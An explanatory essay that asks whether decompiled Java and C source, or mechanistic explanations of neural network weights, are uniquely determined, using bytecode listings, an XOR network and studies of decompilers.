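# Decompiled source code and explanations of neural network weights: is either uniquely determined?

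## Compiled programs, trained weights and the argument that links them

Most software reaches its users in a form that people cannot easily read. A programmer writes source code in a language such as Java, and a compiler translates it into instructions for a machine. A decompiler takes those instructions and writes source code that should behave the same way. Many source programs can compile to the same instructions, so a decompiler returns one plausible source among several. Neural networks, the systems behind current language models, are also hard to read, because what a network computes depends on a long list of numbers called weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what procedure the weights implement, and they often compare the job to reverse engineering compiled software. If the comparison holds, an explanation of a neural network may also be one plausible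 explanation among several.

### A compiled method

A Java compiler produces bytecode, a compact set of instructions for a virtual machine, which is an imaginary computer that other software or hardware can imitate. Oracle, the company that maintains Java, uses this method as an example in its specification of the Java Virtual Machine:

```
int addTwo(int i, int j) {
    return i + j;
}
```

The compiler turns it into four instructions of one byte each:

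```
0  iload_1
1  iload_2
2  iadd
3  ireturn
```

Suppose another part of the program calls the method with 3 and 4. The virtual machine puts 3 in slot 1 and 4 in slot 2. (Slot 0 holds a reference to the object the method belongs to.) The first two instructions copy the contents of slots 1 and 2 onto a stack. The third takes both numbers off the stack and puts their sum, 7, in their place, and the fourth returns the 7 to the caller.

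The names i and j do not appear in these instructions, and a programmer who had used a and b would have got the same four bytes. The bytes also do not show that the source was written in Java. Oracle's *Chapter 1. Introduction* explains that the virtual machine works only from a binary format, the class file, which compilers for other languages can also produce.

Shimane, Yoda and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation*, reviewed 405 studies going back to 1973. They write that decompilation does not generally recover the unique original source. A decompiler builds a higher-level version of the program from the information that remains after compilation. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey and evaluation of source-recovery tools, the practical goal is readable code that does the same thing as the compiled program.

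### A trained network

A network small enough to check by hand can compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and is otherwise 0. The tutorial *XOR Problem* gives weights that do this with two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, between the inputs x₁ and x₂ and the output y:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

Nine numbers define this computation: four 1s that multiply the inputs, the constants 0 and −1 inside the two units, the multipliers 1 and −2 in the last line, and a final constant of 0. These are the weights (engineers often call the constants biases), and they stay the same for every input. The values of h₁ and h₂, called the network's activations, change with the input.

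| Inputs x₁, x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Someone could work out these nine weights with pencil and paper, but developers find the weights of larger networks by training. They start from random weights, run the network on examples and measure its error. They then calculate which small change to each weight would reduce the error, make those changes and repeat the process many times. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that developers design only this process, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

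### Olah's analogy

Mechanistic interpretability aims to supply the missing understanding. Sharkey and colleagues describe three steps that apply equally to an engine, software and a network: break it into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and test those hypotheses. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) requires the resulting explanation to include an algorithm and a mapping from each step to the place in the network where it happens. For the XOR network, the algorithm might be "count the inputs that are on, then subtract two if both are on". The mapping would place the count in h₁ and the test for "both" in h₂.

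The comparison with software is older than this definition. *Visualizing Weights* (2021) likened weights to compiled assembly instructions, and Chris Olah worked out the analogy in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* in June 2022. The first two columns of the table below give Olah's correspondences, and the third applies them to the method and the network above.

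| Ordinary software | Neural network | In the two examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability | Working back from four bytes, or from nine weights |
| Program binary | Network parameters (the weights) | The four bytes; the nine weights |
| Virtual machine, processor or interpreter | Network architecture | The Java Virtual Machine; two hidden units feeding one output |
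| Program state or memory | Layer representation or activations | Slots and stack during one call; h₁ and h₂ on one input |
| Variable or memory location | Neuron or feature direction | Slot 1; h₁ |

A feature, in the last row, is a property of the input that the network represents. The network may represent it with a single neuron, as it does the count with h₁, or with a direction, which is a particular combination of many neurons' values. Olah thinks finding such units is arguably the central task of the field.

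Olah bases the analogy on the size of the input space. The method addTwo accepts 2⁶⁴ pairs of numbers, and no one could understand it by trying them all, yet four instructions describe what happens to every pair. A network's weights are likewise a finite description of its behaviour on every possible input. A network may have hundreds of billions of weights, but compiled operating systems are also very large, and engineers often eventually understand them.

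Researchers still hope to read a network as people read a program, but reading the weights directly can mislead. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026) started from that hope. Its researchers trained a very small language model and rewrote its weights as direct connections between interpretable parts. The largest direct connection from the word fragment "IN" to the output favoured "utions" as the continuation, but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text, and the connection only made predictions worse.

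Olah's analogy covers what a reverse engineer starts with and which parts to look for, but his table has no row for the source program or the compiler. The analogy does not specify what someone reverse engineering a network would be recovering.

### Many-to-one translations and identifiability

A little notation helps here. Let C be a compiler with fixed settings, s a source program and b = C(s) the bytecode. C is many-to-one if there are two different sources s and s′ with C(s) = C(s′). The preimage of b is the set of all sources that compile to it:

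C⁻¹(b) = {s : C(s) = b}

Recovering s from b is an inverse problem, and s is identifiable from b if the preimage of b has exactly one member. Some properties of s can be identifiable even when s is not. For example, every source in the preimage of addTwo's bytecode returns the sum of two integers, so the bytecode determines what the function returns but not the names used in its source.

Méloux and colleagues borrow the term "identifiable" from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely under stated assumptions. They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed standard of validity. Let E_S(w) be the set of explanations that meet standard S for a network with weights w. The explanation is identifiable under S when E_S(w) has exactly one member.

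Which explanations belong to E_S(w) depends on S, as the XOR network shows. One could read h₁ as indicating whether at least one input is on, with 1 and 2 both meaning yes, and describe the network as "at least one, and not both". This description gives the right output on all four inputs, as does the counting description. If S requires only correct outputs, both belong to E_S(w).

A stricter standard would also require an explanation to predict the results of interventions, which are deliberate changes to an internal value. For example, if both inputs are 1, an intervention could change h₁ from 2 to 1. The "at least one, and not both" description predicts that the output would stay at 0, because h₁ would still indicate that at least one input is on. The actual output is 1 − 2 = −1, as the counting description predicts, so the stricter standard rules out only the first description.

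The compiler and its settings determine the preimage of a given piece of bytecode, but the set E_S(w) also depends on what people require of an explanation.

Two explanations can also differ and both be right, as when one is a short summary and the other a detailed account of the same mechanism. Méloux and colleagues therefore count explanations as incompatible only if they serve the same goal and use the same kind of simplification, but describe different algorithms or locate the same algorithm in different places.

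### Three inverse problems

Researchers work backwards from neural networks in several ways that are easily confused. One is to recover the weights of a network that they can query but not inspect. Beiser, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) did this in *Data Augmentation Techniques to Reverse-Engineer Neural Network Weights from Input-Output Queries*, using networks trained on images of handwritten digits. They trained imitator networks on the outputs of a network with 512 hidden units and about 407,000 weights. With 60,000 queries, the imitators matched those outputs closely, but their weights were far from the true ones, with an average cosine distance of 0.715, where 0 means the same direction. With 180,000 queries, including images with added noise that shifted every pixel the same way, the distance fell below one ten-millionth.

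Even then, such methods recover weights only up to certain symmetries. Swapping h₁ and h₂ in the XOR network, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not any output. For a related reason, *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) reports agreement in outputs separately from recovery of weights, since matching outputs do not establish that the weights have been recovered.

Another inverse problem is to recover the training history from the weights. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, used a model's weights before and after later training, along with a small set of sample texts, to estimate what share of the later training data came from each of several categories. For the language model BERT, their average error per share was as low as 0.046, compared with 0.154 for guessing equal shares. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training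 Data from Weights*, searched public web text for documents that would train a similar model, whether or not the original developers had used them. On a news classification task, training on their selection gave 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for random documents and an expert benchmark of 88%.

The question about uniqueness concerns only the step from weights to explanation, where the interpreter already has every weight. The interpreter can also run the network on any input, record every activation and change any of them. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) studies a stricter case, in which a language model sees the weights as text and cannot run the network, and compares this to reading a program. In principle, running the network adds no information about it, because the weights, the architecture and the chosen input already determine every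 result. An engineer with a complete bytecode file is in the same position. Any remaining doubt about the right explanation differs in kind from the doubt Beiser and colleagues faced, which they could reduce by querying the network further.

### The argument

The argument from decompilation to interpretability has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Different source programs compile to identical bytecode.
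2. No one can recover, from the bytecode alone, whatever differs among those sources.
3. Weights stand to their explanation as bytecode stands to its source.
4. So the weights do not fix a unique explanation.

The renamed version of addTwo is enough to establish Premise 1. Oracle's specification also gives the same listing for a *for* loop and a *while* loop that each count to 100. Researchers who decompile native machine code start from the same premise. *Superset Decompilation* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes compilation as many-to-one and treats decompilation as inference under ambiguity.

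Premise 2 follows from the definitions. A procedure that receives only b cannot respond differently to s and s′, since its input is b in both cases. The word "alone" excludes procedures that also use other information. For example, *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, a set of notes from a call with the reverse engineer Itay Yona, advises asking which of many possible implementations the programmer might have chosen. The answer can be a very good guess, but it draws on knowledge of programmers as well as on the file.

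The dispute is over premise 3. The argument requires a trained network to have a counterpart to the source program, but no one wrote one. The essay *Reading Made-Up Minds* describes learning as a compiler whose source is data, which would make the training data that counterpart. But recovering the training data would not explain how the network works.

The other obvious candidate is the mechanism, the algorithm that the network "really" runs. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which proposes a way to find such mechanisms, acknowledges in a footnote that one must first accept that they exist in networks larger than toy models. If they do exist, the explanation may be underdetermined, meaning that there is a right answer but the evidence doesn't single it out. If they don't, the explanation is indeterminate, meaning that there is no right answer for further evidence to identify.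 *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls features "underdetermined" because a network's activity has no unique decomposition into them, but the lack of a unique decomposition is compatible with both underdetermination and indeterminacy.

The conclusion that E_S(w) has more than one member, for whatever standard S interpreters adopt, could be true even if premise 3 is false. A researcher can show it directly, without any view about compilers, by producing two incompatible explanations of one network that both meet the standard. Méloux and colleagues did this with networks small enough for them to list every candidate. Refuting the analogy would therefore remove one reason to believe the conclusion, but it would not show that explanations are unique.

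Even if the argument were sound, it would not establish how much the surviving explanations differ. Two sources for addTwo that differ only in the names of the function's arguments are, for most purposes, the same program, but explanations that attribute different algorithms to a network could lead to different predictions about what it will do after someone modifies it.

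## What a compiler discards and what bytecode still fixes

Premises 1 and 2 of the argument both hold for Java. How much a compiler discards matters more for the comparison with neural networks, because a decompiler can produce source code that differs from the original but behaves exactly the same.

### Recovery and recompilation

As before, C(s) is the bytecode that compiler C produces from source s. A decompiler D goes the other way, so D(b) is the source it produces from bytecode b. One could ask for either of the following:

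Recovery: D(C(s)) = s for every source s

Recompilation: C(D(b)) = b for every b that C can produce

No decompiler D can recover every source if C is many-to-one. Suppose s₁ and s₂ are different sources and C(s₁) = C(s₂) = b. The decompiler returns D(b) for both, so it fails to recover at least one of them. If n sources share the same bytecode, it fails for at least n − 1. The proof assumes nothing about how D works, so a faster computer or a cleverer method would not help. Random guessing would not help either, because if D returns s₁ with probability p given b, it returns s₂ with probability at most 1 − p, whichever of the two the programmer wrote.

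Recompilation is possible in principle. D could go through every Java text in order of length, compile each one with C, and stop at the first whose bytecode is b. The search ends if C can produce b, but a class file compiled from another language may have no Java source that compiles to the same bytes. The result would compile to b but would usually differ from the original, because the shortest source has no comments and tends to have short names.

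Real decompilers do not search like this, and their output often fails to recompile. In *The Strengths and Behavioral Quirks of Java Bytecode Decompilers*, Harrand, Soto-Valero and colleagues (2019) ran eight of them on 2,041 classes from 14 open-source projects. They call a result "strictly equivalent" if it recompiles to the original bytecode, apart from the order of entries in the constant pool (the class file's table of names and constants). Their looser test was whether the recompiled code passed the project's own tests. The best decompiler produced code that compiled for 84% of classes and passed the tests for 78%. These failures come from the tools, not from missing information, since every class's original source compiles and passes the tests.

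### One loop written two ways

The following method counts to 100 and does nothing else:

```
void spin() {
    for (int i = 0; i < 100; i++) {
    }
}
```

A programmer could also write it with *while*, inside an extra pair of braces:

```
void spin() {
    {
        int i = 0;
        while (i < 100) {
            i++;
        }
    }
}
```

With debug information switched off, Oracle's compiler, javac, turns both versions into the same eight instructions, which take up 15 bytes. Ebermann, in *compiling loops in java*, gives this listing for a *for* loop that counts to 100 (the notes on the right are added here):

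```
 0  iconst_0         put 0 on the stack
 1  istore_1         move it to slot 1
 2  iload_1          copy slot 1 to the stack
 3  bipush 100       put 100 on the stack
 5  if_icmpge 14     if slot 1's value is at least 100, go to 14
 8  iinc 1, 1        add 1 to slot 1
11  goto 2           go back to 2
14  return
```

The number on the left is the position of each instruction's first byte. Slot 1 holds the variable i. On each pass the machine compares i with 100, adds 1 to i and jumps back. When i reaches 100, the comparison sends the machine to the return instruction.

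The two versions match because javac compiles both loops with the same routine, genLoop. In javac's source code, a copy of which is at code.yawk.at, the routines for *for* and *while* both call genLoop with a condition, a body and a list of steps to run at the end of each pass. The *for* loop has an empty body and i++ as a step, while the *while* loop has i++ as its body and no steps, so the increment ends up in the same place.

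The extra braces matter because a class file contains, besides instructions, a StackMapTable, which lists the types of the values in the slots at the places where jumps land. Before running a method, the virtual machine's verifier uses this table to check that the code handles its values consistently. In the *for* version, the variable i exists only within the loop, so javac records at position 14 that slot 1 is no longer in use. *JVM flow control in bytecode* shows an entry of this kind after a *for* loop. Without the extra braces, the *while* version's i would exist until the end of the method, and javac would not mark the slot as unused. *Line Numbers* (2020), a page by the developer of the Java decompiler CFR, compares a *for* loop with a *while* loop that lacks the braces and describes their bytecode as exactly the same. That is true of the instructions, but javac's rules would give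 the two methods different stack maps.

Suppose now that the programmer had written this:

```
void spin() {
    {
        int tries = 0;
        while (tries < 100) {   // let the printer warm up
            ++tries;
        }
    }
}
```

The bytecode is the same again, and deleting the comment doesn't change it. No one could tell from the 15 bytes alone that the loop had anything to do with a printer.

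It is possible to count some of the sources that remain. Suppose that the programmer used either *for* or the braced *while*, named the variable with one of the 26 lower-case letters, included or left out the comment about the printer, and wrote the increment as i++, ++i or i += 1. Javac compiles all three increments to the same instruction here. The number of sources is then

2 × 26 × 2 × 3 = 312

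If all 312 were equally likely, no decompiler could return the right one more than once in 312 attempts on average. Programmers have habits, so real tools can guess better than that. The 312 are only a tiny part of the preimage. Excluding Java's few dozen reserved words, there are about 217 billion names of up to eight lower-case letters, and allowing all of them raises the total to about 2.6 trillion. Java sets no limit on the length of a comment, so the full preimage is infinite.

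Some methods that count to 100 compile to different bytecode. If the programmer writes i = i + 1, javac produces four instructions, which load i, load 1, add them and store the result. A reader of the original bytecode can therefore rule out this way of writing the increment, even though it would give the same result.

The count also depends on the compiler. *Eclipse's ECJ vs javac* (2018), another page on CFR's website, shows one *while* loop compiled by javac and by the compiler in the Eclipse programming environment. Javac puts the comparison at the top, as in the listing above, while Eclipse's compiler puts it at the bottom and begins with a jump down to it. The loops in Oracle's specification also have the comparison at the bottom, because they come from version 1.0.2 of Oracle's development kit. One source can therefore have several compiled forms, so C has to stand for a particular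 compiler with particular settings. Each of these compilers can still turn different sources into the same bytecode.

### An inventory

The loop shows only some of what javac discards. The table below covers more source features, again for a file without debug information.

| Feature of the source | What remains in the bytecode |
|---|---|
| Comments, spacing and line breaks | Nothing |
| Choice of *for* or *while* | Nothing, if the loops are otherwise equivalent |
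| Names of local variables | Slot numbers only |
| Whether a local variable is boolean or int | Sometimes nothing |
| Named constants, such as RADIX for 16 | Usually just the value where the code uses it |
| Names of classes, methods and fields | The names |
| Types of a method's arguments and result | The types |
| Calls to other methods | The method's name, argument types and result type |
| Branches, loops and order of operations | Instructions and jumps |

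Method names survive compilation and local variable names do not, because the virtual machine needs only the method names. Benfield and Strobel (2014), in *Anatomy of a Java Decompiler*, explain that a class file lists the argument and result types of every method it calls, so that the virtual machine can check that a matching method exists. If someone has since changed that method's types, the call produces an error instead of unpredictable behaviour. No code outside a method refers to its local variables, so slot numbers are enough to identify them. On a personal website, Boone describes a small class for which several decompilers recovered the class name, the method name and the *for* loop, but not the variable names. The decompiler CFR called the loop counter i instead of x, and another, Fernflower, called the local variables var1 and var2.

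Those decompilers showed the right kind of loop, but this does not contradict the proof. Benfield and Strobel write that there is no way to know for sure which kind the programmer wrote, but that *for* loops follow a recognisable pattern. A decompiler that looks for this pattern will usually be right, but it will misidentify the loop if the programmer wrote the braced *while*.

The boolean case is less obvious. A boolean variable is either true or false, but the virtual machine handles it with the same instructions as an integer, using 1 and 0. These two fragments therefore compile to the same instructions:

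```
boolean done = false;        int done = 0;
if (done) { ... }            if (done != 0) { ... }
```

If done were an argument of the method, its type would be certain, because the class file lists argument types. In Benfield and Strobel's example, the file gives a method's type as (ZII)I, which means that it takes a boolean and two integers and returns an integer. Other small types leave traces even in local variables. In Oracle's version of the counting loop with a short (a 16-bit integer) as the counter, an instruction after each addition cuts the result down to 16 bits. This is good evidence of a short, although a programmer could get the same instructions by using an int and explicitly converting each result to a short.

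Harrand and colleagues found more losses in one short method from Apache Commons Codec, a widely used Java library. The method converts a character to a digit and reports an error if it can't. The programmer had marked a local variable as final, meaning its value must not change, and javac dropped the mark. The source had no *else* after its *if*, but a version with an *else* would have compiled to the same instructions, and the decompiler Dava added one. The programmer had built the error message by joining pieces of text around the constant RADIX. Since RADIX is always 16, javac joined them and stored the finished message.

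Losing the constant doesn't affect how the program runs, but two sources that compile to the same bytecode can produce different programs after the same edit. If a programmer changed RADIX to 8 and recompiled, the error message in the original source would change, but the one in Dava's version would still contain 16.

### Debug tables

A compiler can also keep some of what it would otherwise discard. Benfield and Strobel compile a method called plus, which adds two arguments and stores the sum in a variable before returning it. With debug information switched on, the class file includes a table that maps slots 0, 1 and 2 to the original variable names, a, b and c. Another table maps bytecode positions to source line numbers.

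Line numbers can reveal which kind of loop the programmer wrote. In the *for* loop from *Line Numbers*, the table assigns the start of the loop to line 14, the body to line 15, and the increment to line 14 again, because the increment is part of the loop's first line. In the *while* version, the increment has its own line, so the two loops compile to different files when these tables are included. Different sources can still compile to the same file, since the compiler discards comments either way, but fewer sources share each file.

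This extra evidence is only as reliable as whoever produced the file. Oracle's *Chapter 4. The class File Format* lists both tables among the parts that the virtual machine does not need in order to interpret a class file correctly. Someone could edit the table for plus to name slot 2 "difference", and the method would still return the sum. Benfield and Strobel warn that an obfuscator, a tool that makes compiled code harder to read, might fill these tables with false information while leaving the bytecode valid. CFR's developer gives the same reason for not relying on line numbers.

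The verifier does, however, check the StackMapTable against the instructions. If someone changed the table's entry for slot 1 at the start of the loop from an integer to an object, the verifier would reject the method. The virtual machine thus checks the types it depends on, but not whether a variable's name describes what the variable holds.

### Native code

Java is an easy case for decompilation. Compilers for languages such as C usually produce native code, which a processor runs directly, and they keep much less of the source. In *A Taxonomy of C Decompiler Fidelity Issues*, Dramko, Lacomis and colleagues (2024) compared 235 C functions from four decompilers with the originals, looking for differences that changed a function's behaviour or made it harder to read. Excluding missing names and types, they found more than a thousand differences, which they sorted into 52 kinds. They also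 examined decompiled Java, but it was so close to the original that they found little to classify.

One of their examples is a C function that fills in four fields of a record. A line of the original reads

```
encoder->end = buffer + size;
```

and the decompiler gives

```
*((_QWORD *) (a1 + 8)) = a3 + a2;
```

The decompiled code has lost the record's type and the names of the field and the three variables. The field that the programmer called `end` now appears as the value eight bytes after the address `a1`. The decompiler also added a return value that the original function did not have. Java bytecode would have kept the field's name. Developers often strip native programs, which also removes most of the function names.

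A C compiler may lose more of the source by rearranging or deleting code to make a program faster, but javac does very little of this. In the method plus, for example, it stores the sum in slot 2 and immediately loads it again, although it could have left the sum on the stack. Benfield and Strobel explain that leaving the code unoptimised lets programmers pause the program at any line while looking for errors, and that the virtual machine does most of the optimising later, as the program runs. However, purplesyringa points out in *recovering control flow structures without cfgs* that javac does shorten chains of jumps and keep track of which code can be reached.

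Because javac keeps the unnecessary store and load, the bytecode of plus shows that its source was something like

```
int c = a + b;
return c;
```

and not simply return a + b. An optimising compiler would normally produce the same native code for both. The more a compiler optimises, the more sources end up with the same compiled form, and the less a decompiler can tell about which one the programmer wrote.

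### Identical bytecode runs identically

However much a compiler discards, sources that share their bytecode cannot behave differently. Let R(b, x) be the complete run of bytecode b on input x, including every value in every slot along the way. The clock, random numbers and anything else the program reads count as part of x. If C(s₁) = C(s₂), then

R(C(s₁), x) = R(C(s₂), x) for every x

because both sides describe the same machine running the same bytes on the same input. All 312 versions of the counting loop put the same numbers in slot 1 in the same order. They differ in how someone wrote the program, and in what the text tells a reader about its purpose, but the bytecode fixes what the program does in full.

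Programs with different bytecode can still give the same results. One method could sum the whole numbers from 1 to n with a loop, and another could calculate n(n + 1)/2. For moderate values of n the answers are the same, but the first method's bytecode contains a loop and the second's contains a multiplication and a division. Anyone who can read the instructions can tell which procedure the machine follows.

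This limits what premises 1 and 2 contribute to the argument about neural networks. They show that bytecode doesn't determine the programmer's text, but all the sources that fit the bytecode describe the same steps on the virtual machine. Rival explanations of a network, as Méloux and colleagues define them, attribute different algorithms to it or place the same algorithm in different parts of it. No two sources for the counting loop differ in either way, so if a network's weights fit several such explanations, they leave more undetermined than Java bytecode does.

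## How decompilers choose one source among many

A decompiler has to print one of the many sources that could have compiled to a given piece of bytecode. It works out what it can from the instructions and chooses the rest based on what compilers and programmers usually do.

### From instructions to statements

The method from Apache Commons Codec that converts a character to a digit is short enough to decompile by hand. Harrand, Soto-Valero and colleagues (2020), in *Java Decompiler Diversity and its Application to Meta-decompilation*, print its bytecode, of which this is a shortened version:

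```
 0  iload_0          copy slot 0 to the stack
 1  i2c              convert it to a character
 2  bipush 16        put 16 on the stack
 4  invokestatic     call Character.digit
 7  istore_1         move the result to slot 1
 8  iload_1          copy slot 1 to the stack
 9  iconst_m1        put -1 on the stack
10  if_icmpne 37     if the two differ, go to 37
13  ...              build an error message
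36  athrow           stop with an error
37  iload_1          copy slot 1 to the stack
38  ireturn          return it
```

A decompiler can run these instructions on symbols instead of numbers. Call slot 0 b and slot 1 i. After the first three instructions, the stack holds (char) b and 16. The call takes both off and leaves its result, so the stack now holds the expression Character.digit((char) b, 16). At position 7 that expression moves to slot 1, which gives a complete line of Java:

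```
int i = Character.digit((char) b, 16);
```

The type of i comes from the class file, which lists the result of Character.digit as an integer.

The decompiler then cuts the code wherever a jump starts or lands. Here that gives three blocks, at positions 0 to 10, 13 to 36, and 37 to 38. A map of which block can follow which is called a control-flow graph. The jump at position 10 skips the middle block when i differs from −1, so the middle block is the body of an *if* with the opposite condition:

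```
if (i == -1) {
    throw new DecoderException(...);
}
return i;
```

A backward jump, like the one in the counting loop, would indicate a loop. Some graphs do not fit neatly into *if*s and loops, especially in native code. Dramko and colleagues describe how two decompilers handle these graphs. Phoenix prints a *goto*, a bare jump that makes code hard to follow, while DREAM repeats part of the code to avoid the jump.

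### Compiler patterns and programmers' habits

A decompiler can write the code for the error message, between positions 13 and 36, in two ways that both work. The bytecode creates a StringBuilder (an object for assembling text), gives it the fixed part of the message, adds b and converts the whole to a string. A programmer could have written out those calls, but would usually join the two parts with a plus sign, which javac translated into the same kind of calls. The decompiler Fernflower prints the plus sign, while Dava prints the calls. Harrand and colleagues suggest this is partly because Dava makes no assumptions about which compiler or source language produced the file.

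A decompiler that relies on one compiler's patterns can fail on files from another. Java lets a class call the private constructor of a class nested inside it, but the virtual machine did not allow this. Javac and Eclipse's compiler both worked around this by adding a hidden constructor with one extra argument, always null, but they gave that argument different types. The decompiler Procyon recognises javac's version and removes the null. It leaves the null in Eclipse's version, so the decompiled source calls a constructor that does not exist. Across 1,887 classes, Procyon's output compiled for 85.3% of the files from javac and 81.2% of those from Eclipse's compiler.

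Other rules depend on how programmers usually write code. Dramko and colleagues measured how well two of them work for C. One rule deletes a variable that is written once and read once, and puts its value directly where the code uses it. Decompilers create many such variables. In a large set of decompiled functions, 85.9% of them had no counterpart in the original source, so the rule would usually be right.

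The other rule concerns return values. Compiled C code does not record whether a function returns anything, so a decompiler can assume it doesn't if no other function uses a result. This assumption matched the original source for 76.1% of functions, averaged across projects. Ghidra, a free decompiler from the US National Security Agency, appears to follow the rule, but the commercial decompiler Hex-Rays does not. In a sample of 25 functions, Hex-Rays added an unwanted return value 11 times. Ghidra never did, but it left out a real one once.

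A little probability shows what such rules contribute. Let P(s) be the probability that a programmer writes source s. A fixed compiler turns each source into exactly one piece of bytecode, so for every s in the preimage of b

P(s | b) = P(s) / Σ P(s′), where the sum runs over all s′ in C⁻¹(b)

and P(s | b) = 0 for every other source. The bytecode determines which sources remain possible, but only programmers' habits determine which of them is most likely. Suppose that programmers wrote the counting loop with *for* 99 times for every time they used the braced *while*, and in no other way. A decompiler that always printed *for* would be right 99% of the time, but the evidence for preferring *for* would come entirely from other programs.

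### Learning the habits from human code

People can write only a limited number of rules of this kind, but a neural decompiler learns them from examples. The examples are easy to produce by compiling functions that people have written and pairing each source with its compiled form. *Beyond the C* (Hosseini and Dolan-Gavitt, 2022) trained models on such pairs in C, Go, Fortran and OCaml. Given the compiled code, the model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of source text, so it learns to approximate P(s | b). Its output tends to look natural because people wrote the training examples. This works as long as people also wrote the program being decompiled, which is not true of a trained network.

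The approximation can also give weight to sources outside the preimage. A traditional decompiler can fail to produce output, but Hosseini and Dolan-Gavitt warn that a neural decompiler always produces something, even for code unlike any in its training data, with no guarantee of correctness.

Many recent systems therefore use a language model to improve a traditional decompiler's output. SK2Decompile uses one model for the program's structure and another for its names. *Evaluating Neural Decompilation of Dart AOT Binaries* (Abualazm et al., 2026) describes these as "skeleton" and "skin".

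Shypula, Bastani and Schwartz (2026), in *Decaf*, give an example of what these models add. A C function called createDimensions takes a whole number, size, and finds two whole numbers that multiply to it, as close together as possible. It stores them in an array, larger first. For 12 it stores 4 and 3, and for 7 it stores 7 and 1. Three decompilers worked from the compiled function without its name:

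- Ghidra called it FUN_00101140, with arguments param_1 and param_2. The code is correct but hard to read.
- LLM4Decompile, a language model, called it SplitBij and produced a short, clear loop. The loop lacks the check that the two numbers multiply to size, so for 7 it stores 3 and 2.
- Decaf, the system that Shypula and colleagues built, called it get_shape. Its version is correct, but it takes the "area" of an image and stores the results as "cols" and "rows".

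Nothing in the binary concerns images. An array of two integers can have the same memory layout as a record with two named integer fields, and code that uses either can compile to the same instructions. The model presumably chose an image because programmers often split an area into columns and rows.

Decaf uses a language model to generate 32 candidate sources from Ghidra's output and discards any that don't compile. If a candidate compiles to the same bytes as the original binary, Decaf returns it. Otherwise it returns the candidate that scores highest with a second model, which Shypula and colleagues trained to predict whether two pieces of machine code behave the same. They tested the system on a sample of 1,000 real C functions, compiled with optimisation and stripped of their names. In the last column, edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn the output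 into the original source, divided by the length of the longer text, so lower is better.

| Method | Passes tests | Identical bytes | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idioms, the strongest earlier model | 26.0% | 19.1% | 62.2% |
| Ghidra with full declarations | 80.3% | 40.8% | 70.7% |
| Decaf, one candidate | 59.1% | 38.0% | 59.2% |
| Decaf, best of 32 candidates | 83.9% | 70.9% | 55.5% |

The second row uses an add-on that Shypula and colleagues wrote to make Ghidra declare every type, function and global variable its output mentions. Without it, Ghidra's output passed the tests for only 34.2% of functions. With it, Ghidra, a traditional decompiler, does almost as well on behaviour as Decaf does with 32 attempts. Decaf's main advantages are that its text is closer to the programmer's and that it produces many more exact matches.

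### Three standards of success

The columns of that table correspond to three standards. The one that is strictest about the compiled code requires the output to recompile to identical bytes, and *A Neural-based Program Decompiler* (2019) defines the task this way. Shypula and colleagues note that people who reverse engineer classic video games have long worked to this standard to reconstruct source code that no longer exists.

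Schulte, Ruchti and colleagues automated the search for exact matches in *Evolving Byte-Equivalent Decompilation from “Big Code”*. Their program assembled candidates from pieces of human-written code, compiled them, and compared the results with the target binary. It then changed and recombined the candidates, favouring those that matched parts of the binary the others missed. It found exact matches for 4 of 19 small C programs, and for 10 of 19 when it could also start from Hex-Rays output.

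One of the matches was a program that adds up the even Fibonacci numbers. The original and the reconstruction have these loops:

```
while (tot < MAX) {              while (sum2 < 1000000) {
    num = prev + pprev;              sum1 = y + x;
    prev = pprev;                    y = x;
    pprev = num;                     x = sum1;
    if (num % 2 == 0) {              if (sum1 % 2 == 0) {
        tot = tot + num;                 sum2 = sum2 + sum1;
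    }                                }
}                                }
```

The compiled programs are identical byte for byte, but in the decompiled source every variable has a different name and a plain number replaces the constant MAX. Two of the variables are also long int instead of int, which makes no difference here because both types are 32 bits on the target machine.

Such a match depends on having the right compiler. Schulte and colleagues assumed they knew which compiler and settings had produced the binary, as did Shypula and colleagues for the figures above. When Shypula and colleagues recompiled Decaf's output with Clang instead of the original compiler, GCC, they found no exact matches.

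A looser standard is that the decompiled code should behave the same way as the original on tests. The Java decompiler Procyon met this standard for 78% of classes. CFR met it for 1,713 of the 2,397 classes that Harrand and colleagues tested. For 1,114 of those, the recompiled bytecode was strictly equivalent to the original. For the other 599, the bytecode differed but passed the tests. In one of these 599 classes, CFR had reversed a condition and rearranged the jumps to match, which does not affect the result.

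However, tests can miss mistakes. Liu, Raff and Micinski (2026), in *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*, used automatically generated inputs to check 12,133 decompiled functions that had passed every test supplied with them. They found that 4.9% of the functions behaved differently from the original on at least one input.

For example, the function decode6 converts a cell's number into a column and a row. The cells run through a grid in vertical bands six columns wide, except that the last band can have a different width. In a grid 16 columns wide and 8 rows high, the bands are 6, 6 and 4 columns wide, and the first two contain 2 × 6 × 8 = 96 cells. For cell 100, the original function subtracts 96, uses the remaining 4 to locate the cell in the last band, and returns column 12, row 6. SK2Decompile's version used one variable for both the usual width and the last band's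 width. That variable changed from 6 to 4 before the subtraction, so this version subtracted 2 × 4 × 8 = 64 and returned column 8, row −2. It still passed all ten supplied tests because none of them reached the last band.

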